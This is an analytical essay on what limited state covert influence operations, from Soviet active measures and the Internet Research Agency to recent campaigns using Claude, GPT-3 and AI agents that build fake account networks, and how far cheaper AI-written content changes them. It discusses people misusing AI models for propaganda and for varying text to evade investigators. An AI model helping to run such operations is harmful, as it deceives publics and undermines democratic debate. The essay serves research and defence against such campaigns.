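# Which bottlenecks limited state influence operations, and which ones AI relaxes

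## What a state influence operation needs in order to work

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public or its leaders while hiding who is behind it. Governments have run such operations against one another for at least a century. Their officers have forged letters, bribed editors, steered peace movements, leaked stolen files and, since the 2010s, posed as ordinary citizens on social media. A few of these operations caused political scandals, but many found hardly any readers. Generative AI can now do some of the work that operators used to do by hand. How much difference that makes depends on which parts of the work limited these operations.

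### Covert operations, open propaganda and advertising

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. The glossary in the *Daedalus* essay *Hostile State Disinformation in the Internet Age* uses a much broader definition that includes disaster relief, scholarships and cultural exchanges. The narrower definition is more useful here because it leaves out activities such as scholarship programmes, which don't need to hide who pays for them.

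"Active measures" is the Soviet term for covert political influence. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) separated active measures from espionage and from ordinary diplomacy and information work, and treated deception as their essence. Godson (2017), a Georgetown professor testifying to the US Senate, preferred to define them as overt and covert techniques combined under central direction. The difference between the definitions is smaller in practice, because the Soviet Union used its open and hidden channels together. In the State Department's example, Novosti, the official Soviet news agency, might keep repeating a forgery's contents even after the United States had exposed it.

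Open propaganda carries its sponsor's name, as does most advertising. In 2014, advertisements on Washington buses for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, attacked the case for the Iraq war and told passers-by to go to RT for a "second opinion". Readers could discount these claims because they knew the source. An influence operation hides its sponsor to avoid this, which creates many of its other difficulties. Because it can't buy space in its sponsor's name, it has to invent authors, find outlets that will publish them and keep the arrangement from being exposed.

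An influence operation can use true content. *What Is Disinformation?*, the introduction to Rid's history *Active Measures*, describes a pamphlet about racial violence in the United States that Soviet intelligence produced in 1960. The lynchings in it were real, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, distributed it in more than a dozen African countries under the name of an African American activist group that did not exist. Rid says an active measure always involves some deception, about either its content or its source. It is also the methodical work of a bureaucracy and has a purpose, usually to weaken an adversary.

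### The stages, and what each one requires

Analysts often describe an influence operation as a chain of steps. Bruce Schneier's *Towards an Information Operations Kill Chain* (2019) lists eight, from finding divisions in a society to working for long-term impact. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) has ten phases and begins earlier, with the email addresses, accounts and offices an operation must acquire. Both are meant to help defenders decide where to disrupt an operation. Nimmo and Hutchins include only what an investigator can observe, so they record an attempt to engage people whether or not it succeeds. Judging an operation's effect also requires studying its audience.

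In an invented case, the government of Varnia wants the parliament of neighbouring Tolmark to reject a lease for an allied air base. Varnia's intelligence service first needs an achievable aim and a quarrel it can use. Tolmark's fishermen already complain that the base would close part of their harbour, so the service decides to feed that complaint. To choose well, it has to know who is angry, which members of parliament are wavering and what people already believe. *Disinformation* (Rid, 2017), a statement to the US Senate, quotes Rolf Wagenbreth, who ran the disinformation department of the Stasi, the East German security service, for over two decades. Wagenbreth described the craft as a patient effort to exploit even the smallest "cracks" between enemies and within their elites.

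The service then needs a dozen articles, a forged defence-ministry memo about plans to expand the base, and several hundred comments. *Labour* means the working hours spent producing this material and the money that pays for them, whatever the quality of the result.

The material also has to pass as Tolmarkian. This takes *language skill*, the ability to use grammar, idiom and local references well enough that a native reader takes the writer for a compatriot. Goldstein and colleagues list small slips that give operators away, such as a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe.

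Even a flawless article doesn't help Varnia if nobody reads it. *Placement* means getting material into a channel that already has a real audience, such as the harbour town's newspaper, a fishermen's Facebook group or a speech in parliament. Editors, moderators and ranking algorithms that Varnia doesn't control can keep the material out. Operators therefore often launder a claim, passing it through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it seems independently reported.

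If the newspaper prints the memo, its readers still have to believe the memo is genuine. *Credibility* is their readiness to believe it, and it depends as much on the audience as on the source. The fishermen may trust a local paper that civil servants in the capital find laughable.

Varnia's goal is *persuasion*, a change in opinion or policy, and belief in the memo may not produce it. A reader can accept that the memo is real and still support the base because it brings jobs. Persuasion is harder when the message contradicts what people already think. Some operations don't need it. Goldstein and colleagues point to campaigns that only try to distract an audience from an awkward story, and the quality of each message matters far less for those.

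Varnia also has to hide its role, at least until the vote. If reporters trace the memo to Varnia a week early, coverage in Tolmark will shift to Varnian meddling. *Secrecy* is a matter of degree, though. Rid found that intelligence services in both East and West came to see tight security as not worth the effort, and that partial or late exposure could even help the attacker.

Finally, the service wants *feedback*, which is whatever lets operators tell whether their work caused an outcome and decide what to repeat. If parliament rejects the lease by three votes, the memo may have caused the defeat, or the finance minister may have been against the cost all along.

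Labour, language skill, placement and credibility are separate requirements, though they are easy to confuse because a successful operation has all four. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion had plenty of labour but very little placement. It posted forged documents and accompanying articles on more than 300 platforms and forums, but real users typically ignored them, as Ben Nimmo recounts in an essay for the handbook by Jackson and Smith (2022), *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations*.

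A forgery that surfaced in Nigeria in April 1983 was clumsily worded, but it had newspapers behind it and readers willing to believe it. It purported to be an internal US embassy memo recommending the murder of two prominent politicians, and it used the phrase "wet affairs", a literal translation of Soviet intelligence jargon for assassinations. Two opposition newspapers headlined the charge, wire services carried it elsewhere in Africa, and it gained some credence in Nigeria despite American denials. This account comes from a State Department report in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Active Measures* folder. The department had a stake in the dispute, but its account is easier to trust because it concedes a success to the other side.

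### The organisations behind the operations

Offices with budgets and reporting lines ran Soviet active measures. Service A of the KGB's First Chief Directorate, the foreign intelligence arm, handled the covert work. It coordinated with the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which managed front organisations. These organisations, such as the World Peace Council, presented themselves as independent, but Moscow controlled them. The KGB also used agents of influence, people prominent in their own country's politics, press or business who concealed their tie to the KGB.

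Allied services did some of the Soviet Union's disinformation work. The US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) singled out Czechoslovakia and East Germany as partners in distributing forgeries. Wagenbreth's Department X handled the work in East Germany, and the StB, the state security service, handled it in Czechoslovakia. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968, told Rid that there were more than ten thousand individual disinformation operations during the Cold War. This is one man's estimate and covers two decades after he left, so it is safer to treat it as an order of magnitude than as a count.

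Western governments did the same kind of work for a while. The CIA called it "political warfare" and practised it most aggressively in 1950s Berlin, with fronts, forgeries and leaks. Rid judges that the agency was at least the equal of its Soviet opponents there in that decade, but he says it had withdrawn from disinformation almost completely by the time the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, while the Eastern services expanded.

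Russian operations picked up again in the late 2000s after a long lull, and by 2016 two different organisations were trying to influence American voters. The GRU, Russian military intelligence, broke into Democratic Party accounts and released what it found through invented fronts such as the website DCLeaks and a supposed lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0. The Internet Research Agency, a nominally private company in St Petersburg, paid staff to run online accounts posing as Black Americans or conservative activists. In 2016 it drew people to both a protest and a counter-protest at an Islamic centre in Houston.

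Sponsorship has since become harder to map. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) lists China's sponsors as party organs such as the United Front Work Department, along with the Ministry of State Security, the army and the Taiwan Affairs Office. They direct a large network of companies, influencers and other individuals, and outsiders can seldom tell exactly who does what. Contractors make sponsorship harder still to trace. In 2019 Australian analysts studied 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese government. Some had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched at the same time to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. One of the analysts, Jacob Wallis, writes in Jackson and Smith's handbook that the team suspected a proxy had bought these accounts on the influence-for-hire market. State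 broadcasters such as RT still operate openly.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover an operation want to know how serious it is long before anyone could survey its audience. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper, proposes a way to judge this using only what outsiders can see. The analyst counts the communities that encountered the material and the platforms that carried it. A community is a set of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readership. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities' public statements as well as social networks. Most of the examples below come from Nimmo's later essay.

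| Category | How far the material travels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Automated Twitter accounts that repost only one another |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | An Internet Research Agency campaign of October 2019 that reached both Black Lives Matter supporters and conservatives, but only on Instagram |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts in late 2020 |
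| 4 | Mainstream media, reporting uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities and politicians with large followings | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

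A category describes a moment in a campaign better than it describes the whole campaign. In November 2020, Spamouflage put out a video with a garbled headline. A Facebook page with no followers posted it, as did a cluster of Twitter accounts that had cartoon cats for profile pictures and amplified only one another, which made it Category Two. Another Spamouflage video, about the pandemic in the United States, went out on the same three platforms and reached Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to his 1.7 million followers.

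The scale measures how far an operation spread, which Nimmo says indicates only its potential impact. He treats going unseen as a sign of failure but does not count being seen as success. If an operation needed a mass audience, a low category is therefore good evidence that it failed, but a high one is only weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Even Category Six is based on an event, such as the summoning of an ambassador, rather than on what the public came to believe.

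Nimmo's scale is a poor fit for operations that don't seek a large audience. The KGB used the term "silent" for measures that reached their target without any publicity. In Rid's most striking case, the Stasi engineered the outcome of the West German parliament's no-confidence vote of April 1972, which kept the chancellor in office. The operation produced no shares or headlines to count while it was under way. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, makes the same objection using a newer case. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a business had used its model Claude to run fake political personas for paying clients. Anthropic said that operations built on relationships and on joining communities needed a separate measure in addition to Nimmo's.

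### What a language model adds in principle

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast quantities of text and can write, translate and converse on request. Varnia's service could use one to draft its articles in minutes, in idiomatic Tolmarkian, and to word each comment differently so that investigators cannot find the network by searching for copied text. The model could also keep up a persona's private conversations and sort through the replies. It therefore helps most directly with labour and language skill, and may also help with secrecy, persuasion and feedback. Goldstein and colleagues expected in early 2023 that falling costs would draw in more propagandists and make new tactics practical, such as one-to-one chat. They also noted that a propagandist needs a means of distribution and an audience open to the message, as well as a capable model and access to it. Hanhijärvi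 finds that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, mainly to boost tactics they already had. A model does not come with a newspaper's readers or reputation, but it can help an operator try to win them, for instance by drafting a pitch to an editor or keeping an invented expert consistent over months of correspondence.

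## How to tell which constraint was the binding one

Suppose Varnia's service can write 500 articles a month and the harbour newspaper will print two of them. If a model lets the service write 5,000, the paper will still print two. Placement is then the binding constraint, meaning the one whose easing would increase the operation's effect most. Now suppose the editor would print twenty, but the service's only fluent writer of Tolmarkian finishes two a month. Language skill is then the binding constraint, and the same model could help a great deal. An outside observer would see two articles a month in both cases and could not tell them apart.

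Economists face this problem in poor countries, where almost everything is in short supply. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes finding the obstacle whose removal would raise growth most and dealing with it first. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) lists four signs that a shortage is binding: the scarce thing commands a high price, growth picks up when the shortage eases, firms go out of their way to get around the shortage, and firms that need little of the scarce thing do better than firms that need a lot. Whether a shortage is binding always depends on what else is scarce. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, have less schooling than other Mexicans, but they also earn 35.8% less than comparable workers elsewhere with the same schooling. If a lack of schooling were employers' main constraint, we would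 expect them to pay extra for workers who had it.

These signs give three tests for influence operations: what operators paid most to obtain, what changed when only one constraint eased, and what failed operations lacked that successful ones had.

### What operators paid most to obtain

Getting a scarce resource can take time, risk and favours as well as money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded that station in 2017. To get the material onto the national broadcaster too, the operators traded airtime for places on a training programme that Russian state media run for foreign journalists. The sponsors built a radio station and bartered for a second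 outlet, while producing the text took very little, which is a good sign that placement was scarce.

Other workarounds suggest a different shortage, that of original, fluent writing. Goldstein and colleagues recount how the GRU's front site Inside Syria Media Center was exposed when its invented journalists plagiarised one another. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for. This was risky, and some of the freelancers did investigate and expose their employers. Operators who took that risk must have badly wanted such articles, which a language model can now supply.

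High spending on an input doesn't prove that it was scarce. Wages can dominate a budget simply because the method uses many people. If the operator would give more for one more outlet than for one more writer, outlets are the tighter constraint. Prices can also mislead, as Santos and Hani warn about economies with capped interest rates or subsidised electricity. In an influence operation, a ministry may lend staff for nothing, and the front page of a hostile country's most trusted newspaper may not be for sale at any price, so neither appears in the accounts. Spending on contractors is a further distortion, because clients may be paying for whatever looks impressive. On a Lawfare podcast, Rid described a feedback loop in which collective fear of influence operations helps to explain why so many contractors are in the business.

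### What changed when one constraint eased

Generative AI has produced something close to a natural experiment, because text became cheap to produce for nearly every operator within a few years while trusted outlets remained as hard to get into as before. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the network-analysis company Graphika, examined what happened next in well-documented operations, many of them linked to Russia or China. Production became faster and larger, but engagement figures suggested that few real users were paying attention. The Russia-linked operation CopyCop, for example, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its posts still drew minimal engagement. This suggests that a shortage of writers was not what kept these audiences small, since they should otherwise have grown along with the output.

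*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower comparison, studying one Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. This holds more of the other conditions constant than comparing different operations does. A rise in articles after the switch would mean that labour had limited the site's output, but showing that it had limited reach would require a rise in readers.

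The choice of outcome can completely change which constraint appears to have been binding. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explain how they measured Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and spreads them through influencers. They followed 11 stories accusing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption. Many of the stories contained a word that nobody had previously connected with him, such as "Cartier" in a story about a jewellery spree. The researchers counted the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy, and the share of them that also used that word, before and after each story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted on average for about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy. If the sponsor wanted people to talk about corruption, the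 campaign worked and persuasion was never a constraint. If the sponsor wanted people to believe the stories, the figure is weak evidence of success, because a keyword count also includes posts that mock or debunk them.

Easing one constraint can also appear to do nothing when two constraints bind together. A letter to Tolmark's newspaper needs both fluent prose and a believable author. Varnia could fix only one of these, see no change, and wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a new tool for audience growth that came from an election or a change in a platform's moderation at the same time.

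### What failed operations lacked

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them. Anthropic found no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts and rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Radio Lengo Songo's operation, another of the 2026 cases, reached Category Four. Both operations used Claude to write, but only the radio station had listeners. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic shut down the LKM account before the sites could build an audience, and because the radio campaign supported the country's own government.

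Storm-1516 allows a comparison between methods. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), the group appears to include former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin's "troll factory", the Internet Research Agency. JD Vance repeated one of its stories. If the staff do overlap, the main change is that they now give stories to influencers who already have followers, whereas the agency relied heavily on personas it had built itself. But the staff also have years more experience, and X has changed.

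Comparisons within one operation leave fewer differences to account for. The two Spamouflage videos from 2020 shared a network and platforms, so labour and language skill are unlikely to explain why only one broke out. But luck might explain it, because breakouts are so rare that a single retweet can make an operation look well designed.

This test is weakest at judging how much secrecy matters. Analysts can compare only operations that have been exposed, which leaves out the successful ones that stayed hidden, so they could study hundreds of cases and still underestimate the value of good concealment.

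### How far cheaper content goes

Two short calculations help to separate a fall in cost from a gain in effect. Let an operation's whole budget be 1 and let content take a share *s* of it. If content becomes *k* times cheaper, that part of the bill falls from *s* to *s/k*, and the total saving is

*s*(1 − 1/*k*).

If content takes up 30% of the budget (*s* = 0.3) and becomes ten times cheaper (*k* = 10), the operation saves 27%. Making content a hundred times cheaper raises the saving only to 29.7%, and the saving can never exceed 30%, because the other 70% of the budget goes on things that have not become cheaper. An operator who uses the 27% saving to expand every part of the operation equally can make it about 1.4 times as large.

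Writing's share of the budget matters more than the size of the price cut. For an operation that does little except write, with *s* = 0.8, the same tenfold fall saves 72% and pays for about 3.6 times as much activity. The formula also leaves out newcomers who could never afford writers. Goldstein's co-author Micah Musser modelled when machine drafting is cheaper than human writing.

An operator might instead spend the saving on volume and hope that something gets through. Suppose each item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, meaning that a real audience outside the operation's own accounts picks it up. If the items are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* items succeeds is

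1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

A hundred items give about a 1% chance, 10,000 give about 63%, and 30,000 give about 95%. On these numbers, enough text substitutes for placement.

But items that come from the same accounts are not independent. If only one network of accounts in a hundred has any real followers, and each item posted through such a network has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking out, the average chance per item across all networks is still 1 in 10,000. Yet an operator who pushes 10,000 items through one network succeeds only about 1% of the time, because the other 99% of the time the network has no real followers to read them. Spreading the same 10,000 items evenly over 100 separate networks raises the chance to about 47%. The binding constraint in this example is the number of separate chances to find readers, which producing more text does not increase.

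If each of LKM's 8,913 articles had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance of at least one breakout would have been 59%. One campaign's failure to produce a breakout is quite compatible with that figure. Independence is also doubtful, because the sites shared hosting, which let investigators tie them to one operator, and on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another.

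Software that creates accounts could matter more than software that writes. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (*New York Times*, 2026), Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open networks of fake accounts and fill them with posts. US officials and security researchers said humans were minimally involved, though the campaigns were crude. A hundred new networks give an operation a hundred separate chances to succeed only if each can find followers and a platform can't remove them all at once.

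### What forecasters expected AI to ease

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early forecast. Ben Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model excelled at producing short variations on a theme with little human help. It could also imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, although the researchers could not tell how potential followers would react. For messages aimed at particular groups, they paired the model with people who wrote the prompts and chose the best results. In a survey, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that the model had written and people had selected.

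Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would not replace everyone in a disinformation operation but would help them produce far more messages of moderate to high quality. All six tasks took text as input and produced text as output, and the survey showed messages to people who had agreed to take part. The study therefore provides much evidence about labour and some about persuasion, but it could not test placement. The researchers' advice to defenders fits this reading, since they recommend targeting fake accounts and other infrastructure rather than trying to work out who or what wrote the text.

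The 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues covered more ground. It sorted the likely changes into who runs campaigns, how they behave and what they publish. Rearranged by constraint, the two forecasts look like this:

| Constraint | 2021 forecast | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Small human teams produce many more messages | Cheaper content draws in more propagandists and helps firms for hire |
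| Language skill | The model can match a given style or worldview | Writers who lack local knowledge make fewer mistakes |
| Secrecy | Machine text blends in with human writing | Investigators find less copied text to trace |
| Feedback | Operators can try many variants | Testing on one platform before using others becomes cheaper |
| Persuasion | Selected messages shift some survey answers | Personal chats and tailored articles might persuade more |
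| Placement | Campaigns still depend on accounts and other infrastructure | Campaigns still need a means of distribution |

The 2021 entry on feedback comes from Buchanan's comments in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021).

By November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that expectations of more sophisticated and convincing operations had been largely overstated. The operations they reviewed had expanded, but their output included broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and, on some CopyCop sites, AI prompts left in published articles. The labour constraint had eased about as the forecasters expected, but there was much less evidence of gains in credibility.

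Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, returned to the subject in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026). She argues that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. In her opening examples, which concern production, Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. She separates production from persuasion and power, which is important because producing more or better content may not lead to either, especially if readers' demand limits misinformation more than its supply does, as some researchers argue.

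### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives and defectors can reveal operations that outsiders never noticed, such as the Stasi's part in the 1972 no-confidence vote. They are also the best sources on what a service wanted and what it gave up to get it. But officers writing to their superiors have a strong incentive to claim credit, and defectors rely on memory. Access to the archives is also uneven. The Stasi's files opened because East Germany collapsed, while most of the KGB's remain closed.

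Indictments and leaks give a similar inside view much sooner. In 2024 the US Justice Department released an affidavit on Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of the *Washington Post* and Fox News. But prosecutors choose facts that establish who did what, and they rarely need to show that any reader changed their mind. Leaked company papers have a different weakness, because contractors have a reason to exaggerate what they sell. GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claims in leaked papers to use AI to profile people and tailor messages to them on a large scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found no compelling evidence of such a campaign in operation.

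When a platform takes down a network, it often publishes data on the network's accounts and engagement. These data are better evidence on placement than anything in the sponsor's own files, but they cover only the networks that someone caught, and crude networks are easier to catch. This may explain why Graphika's findings differ from those in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies. The contractor trained machine-learning models to find pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X that nobody had publicly attributed, and compared data from 2024 to 2026. It found that operators were making accounts behave more like people instead of flooding the site. Studying unattributed accounts helps correct the bias in takedown data, but these accounts have no confirmed sponsor against which to check the models' results.

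Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause because the researcher can change one factor and hold the others constant. Most do this by showing participants the message directly, which removes the placement problem, but some use real channels. Goldstein and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. This is good evidence that language skill was no longer an obstacle in that channel, but anyone can email a legislator, so the result may not apply to channels with restricted access, such as a newspaper's front page.

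### The selection effect in threat reports

Threat reports are AI and platform companies' accounts of misuse that they found and stopped. Those from AI companies can describe an operation while its operators are still building it, which hardly any other source can do. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers nine influence operations, which the company presents as "the most notable and novel" activity it had found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic also says that once an operation goes live, the company can no longer observe it directly and relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other firms.

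A case therefore has to pass several filters before it becomes public. The operator must use that company's model, which excludes the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe, since those ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. The company must then detect the operation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, points out that companies that invest more in detection uncover more violations. If two companies each host 100 operations, and one catches 80 while the other catches 10, the more careful company will appear to host eight times as many. Finally, someone must decide the case is worth publishing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, has the same difficulty with public disclosures and warns that its counts cannot show how common such failures are.

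These filters bias the evidence in different directions. A preference for novel cases makes operators look more inventive than they usually are, and missing the users of downloaded models makes AI-assisted operations look rarer than they are. Early bans make operations look weaker than they might have become. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, but in several cases it had stopped the operation before an audience could form. It also found that material distributed by state media had the widest authentic reach. Early bans can't fully explain that difference in reach, though the state outlets already had audiences long before Claude wrote material for them.

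A subtler bias is that people ask a language model for things it can do, so its logs fill up with drafting, translation and planning even when the operator's real problem is a lack of audience. The operator in the Central African Republic could ask Claude for scripts and staff contracts, but not for an FM frequency. To learn where the text ran, investigators have to look for it outside the logs. Anthropic did this for some of the Russian state-media material and found matches ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast.

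## Staff and money

A language model saves staff time, so its value to an influence operation depends on whether staff time was scarce. Large states could usually find enough staff. A labour shortage more plausibly limited how many campaigns a state could run at once, and excluded smaller groups that could never have paid for a troll farm.

### What the Soviet Union spent

In February 1980 the House Intelligence Committee released a CIA study of Soviet covert propaganda. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980), the agency believed that the KGB had as many as 50 technicians working on forgeries. The agency also estimated that in 1979 the Soviet Union spent at least $200 million on special campaigns, some of them covert, to separate the United States from its friends.

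Time's *Moscow tries harder*, an article from the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency, reports a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union spent $3.3 billion a year on propaganda of every kind. Radio Moscow's foreign service accounted for $700 million of that, and the foreign work of TASS, the state news agency, for another $550 million. If the two estimates are comparable, the special campaigns made up roughly 6% of the spending, and Radio Moscow's foreign service alone cost more than three times as much as all of them.

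Most of this spending went to open propaganda, but the forgers relied on the same channels to repeat their work, and the Soviet Union evidently spent far more on reaching people than on forging documents. The totals may be inflated. Congress was debating whether to give the CIA a freer hand in its own covert operations, so the agency had a reason to make the Soviet effort look large. Headcounts are even less certain. *Beyond Propaganda* cites an estimate of up to 15,000 people at the peak, which presumably includes party and state bodies well outside the KGB.

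The workload of the KGB's Tokyo office suggests that it was short of staff. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected from Tokyo, told the same committee in July 1982 that the office's active measures group had five officers, who ran about 25 agents. Moscow sent the office three to five directives a day, and the office carried out about a third of them. Levchenko did not say why it didn't carry out the rest.

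Five officers could do only a limited amount of work, but extra writers might not have helped them. Levchenko handled ten agents and contacts, which meant 20 to 25 secret meetings a month. His training had included six years of Japanese studies, a year at intelligence school and most of a year at a Soviet magazine, learning to pass as a journalist. The KGB's own forgery specialists produced one of its most successful forgeries of the 1970s, a political will attributed to China's late premier Zhou Enlai. Its Tokyo officers supplied the agent who published it, who was close to the owner of a newspaper that sold more than three million copies a day. A machine that drafted text would not have increased the number of officers who could recruit and run such an agent, because they took years to train.

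### Troll farms and government employees

The Internet Research Agency was far cheaper. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collects journalists' findings about its pay. A 2014 BuzzFeed News report put that year's budget at $10 million and the staff at 600, with half the budget set aside for cash payments, probably wages. If so, average pay was about $8,300 a year.

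The US indictment of February 2018 describes an operation that had grown by 2016. By September of that year, the monthly budget of the wider project, which also addressed Russians, exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million. The agency had separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance, and the team that targeted Americans had more than 80 employees.

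The Russian team wrote less than its size might suggest. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the team at 400 people and its peak output during the 2016 election at almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, or two or three pieces each. Yet in 2022 a reporter who got a job at Cyber Front Z, an apparently related Russian outfit, found that each employee had to write 200 comments a shift, or 1,000 in a five-day week. The two counts must cover different things, and many of the 400 may have worked on other audiences. Even so, headcount is a poor guide to how much writing an operation needs.

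Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, whose work Musser cites, estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. They concluded that most of the writers, nicknamed the "50 cent army", were salaried government employees, although people had long assumed they earned a small fee for each post. At 15 posts an hour, the midpoint of the rates reported for Russian operators, 448 million posts would take about 30 million hours, or some 15,000 people working full time. Much of this output addressed readers inside China, so it is better evidence of the labour a large state can call on than of foreign campaigns.

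### Whether labour was ever scarce

Writing posts appears to have been very cheap for Russia. Reported wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and reported output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post would have cost between 6 cents and $1.91. Musser's average is 44 cents. At that rate, ten million posts would cost about $4.4 million, less than half of what the Internet Research Agency spent in 2014.

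Poorer governments also posted in large volumes. Musser estimated from the size of the files in Twitter's data releases that state-linked accounts had posted 17 million tweets for Serbia, 3.8 million for Venezuela and 2 million for Cuba. Some of the tweets in the releases were automated, such as the Quran verses that Egyptian and Saudi accounts posted in bulk. But if Cuba could post two million tweets, a shortage of writers is unlikely to have stopped many governments from running influence operations.

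The opposing argument is that wages are only part of the cost of labour. Someone also has to recruit the writers, supervise them and keep their accounts active, and Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than filling it with content. Each additional campaign needs people who know the country and the dispute. Governments have also paid private firms to run influence operations, and public contracts suggest they spent at least $60 million this way between January 2019 and November 2020. They may have lacked the capacity to do the work themselves, although hiring a contractor also gives a government someone else to blame.

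The argument is stronger for anyone poorer than a government. At Internet Research Agency pay, 20 writers would cost about $166,000 a year, which a ministry could easily afford but a local party activist working alone could not. So labour probably did limit who could run a campaign. It may also have limited how many campaigns a state ran, but the evidence for that is weaker, and Levchenko's unfinished directives could equally reflect a shortage of agents with the right access.

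### Musser's cost model

Musser compares two ways of producing a short social media post. A person can write it, or review a language model's drafts and keep the good ones.

The cost of a handwritten post is the hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *L*. For machine drafts, let α be how many times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post. Each draft then costs *w*/(α*L*) in wages, plus a fee *IC* for running the model. Only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, perhaps after a light edit, so the operator needs 1/*p* drafts for each post. Using the model is cheaper when

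(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

Take a worker who earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, at 40 cents each. If the worker reviews six times as fast as that, an hour covers 90 drafts, and each draft costs just under 7 cents in wages. With a cent for the model, the total is 7.7 cents a draft. The result now depends on how many drafts are good enough:

| Usable drafts | Cost of one usable post | Compared with writing by hand |
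|---|---|---|
| Three in four | 10 cents | 74% cheaper |
| One in four | 31 cents | 23% cheaper |
| One in six | 46 cents | 15% dearer |

Nobody had good values for most of these quantities, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from plausible ranges. On average, using the model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable, with 95% of the estimates of this threshold falling between 12% and 51%. If three-quarters were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with estimates from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

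The saving is large relative to the original cost, but that cost was small. The average saving is less than a third of the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget, even for twice as many tweets as Musser could attribute to Russia in Twitter's releases.

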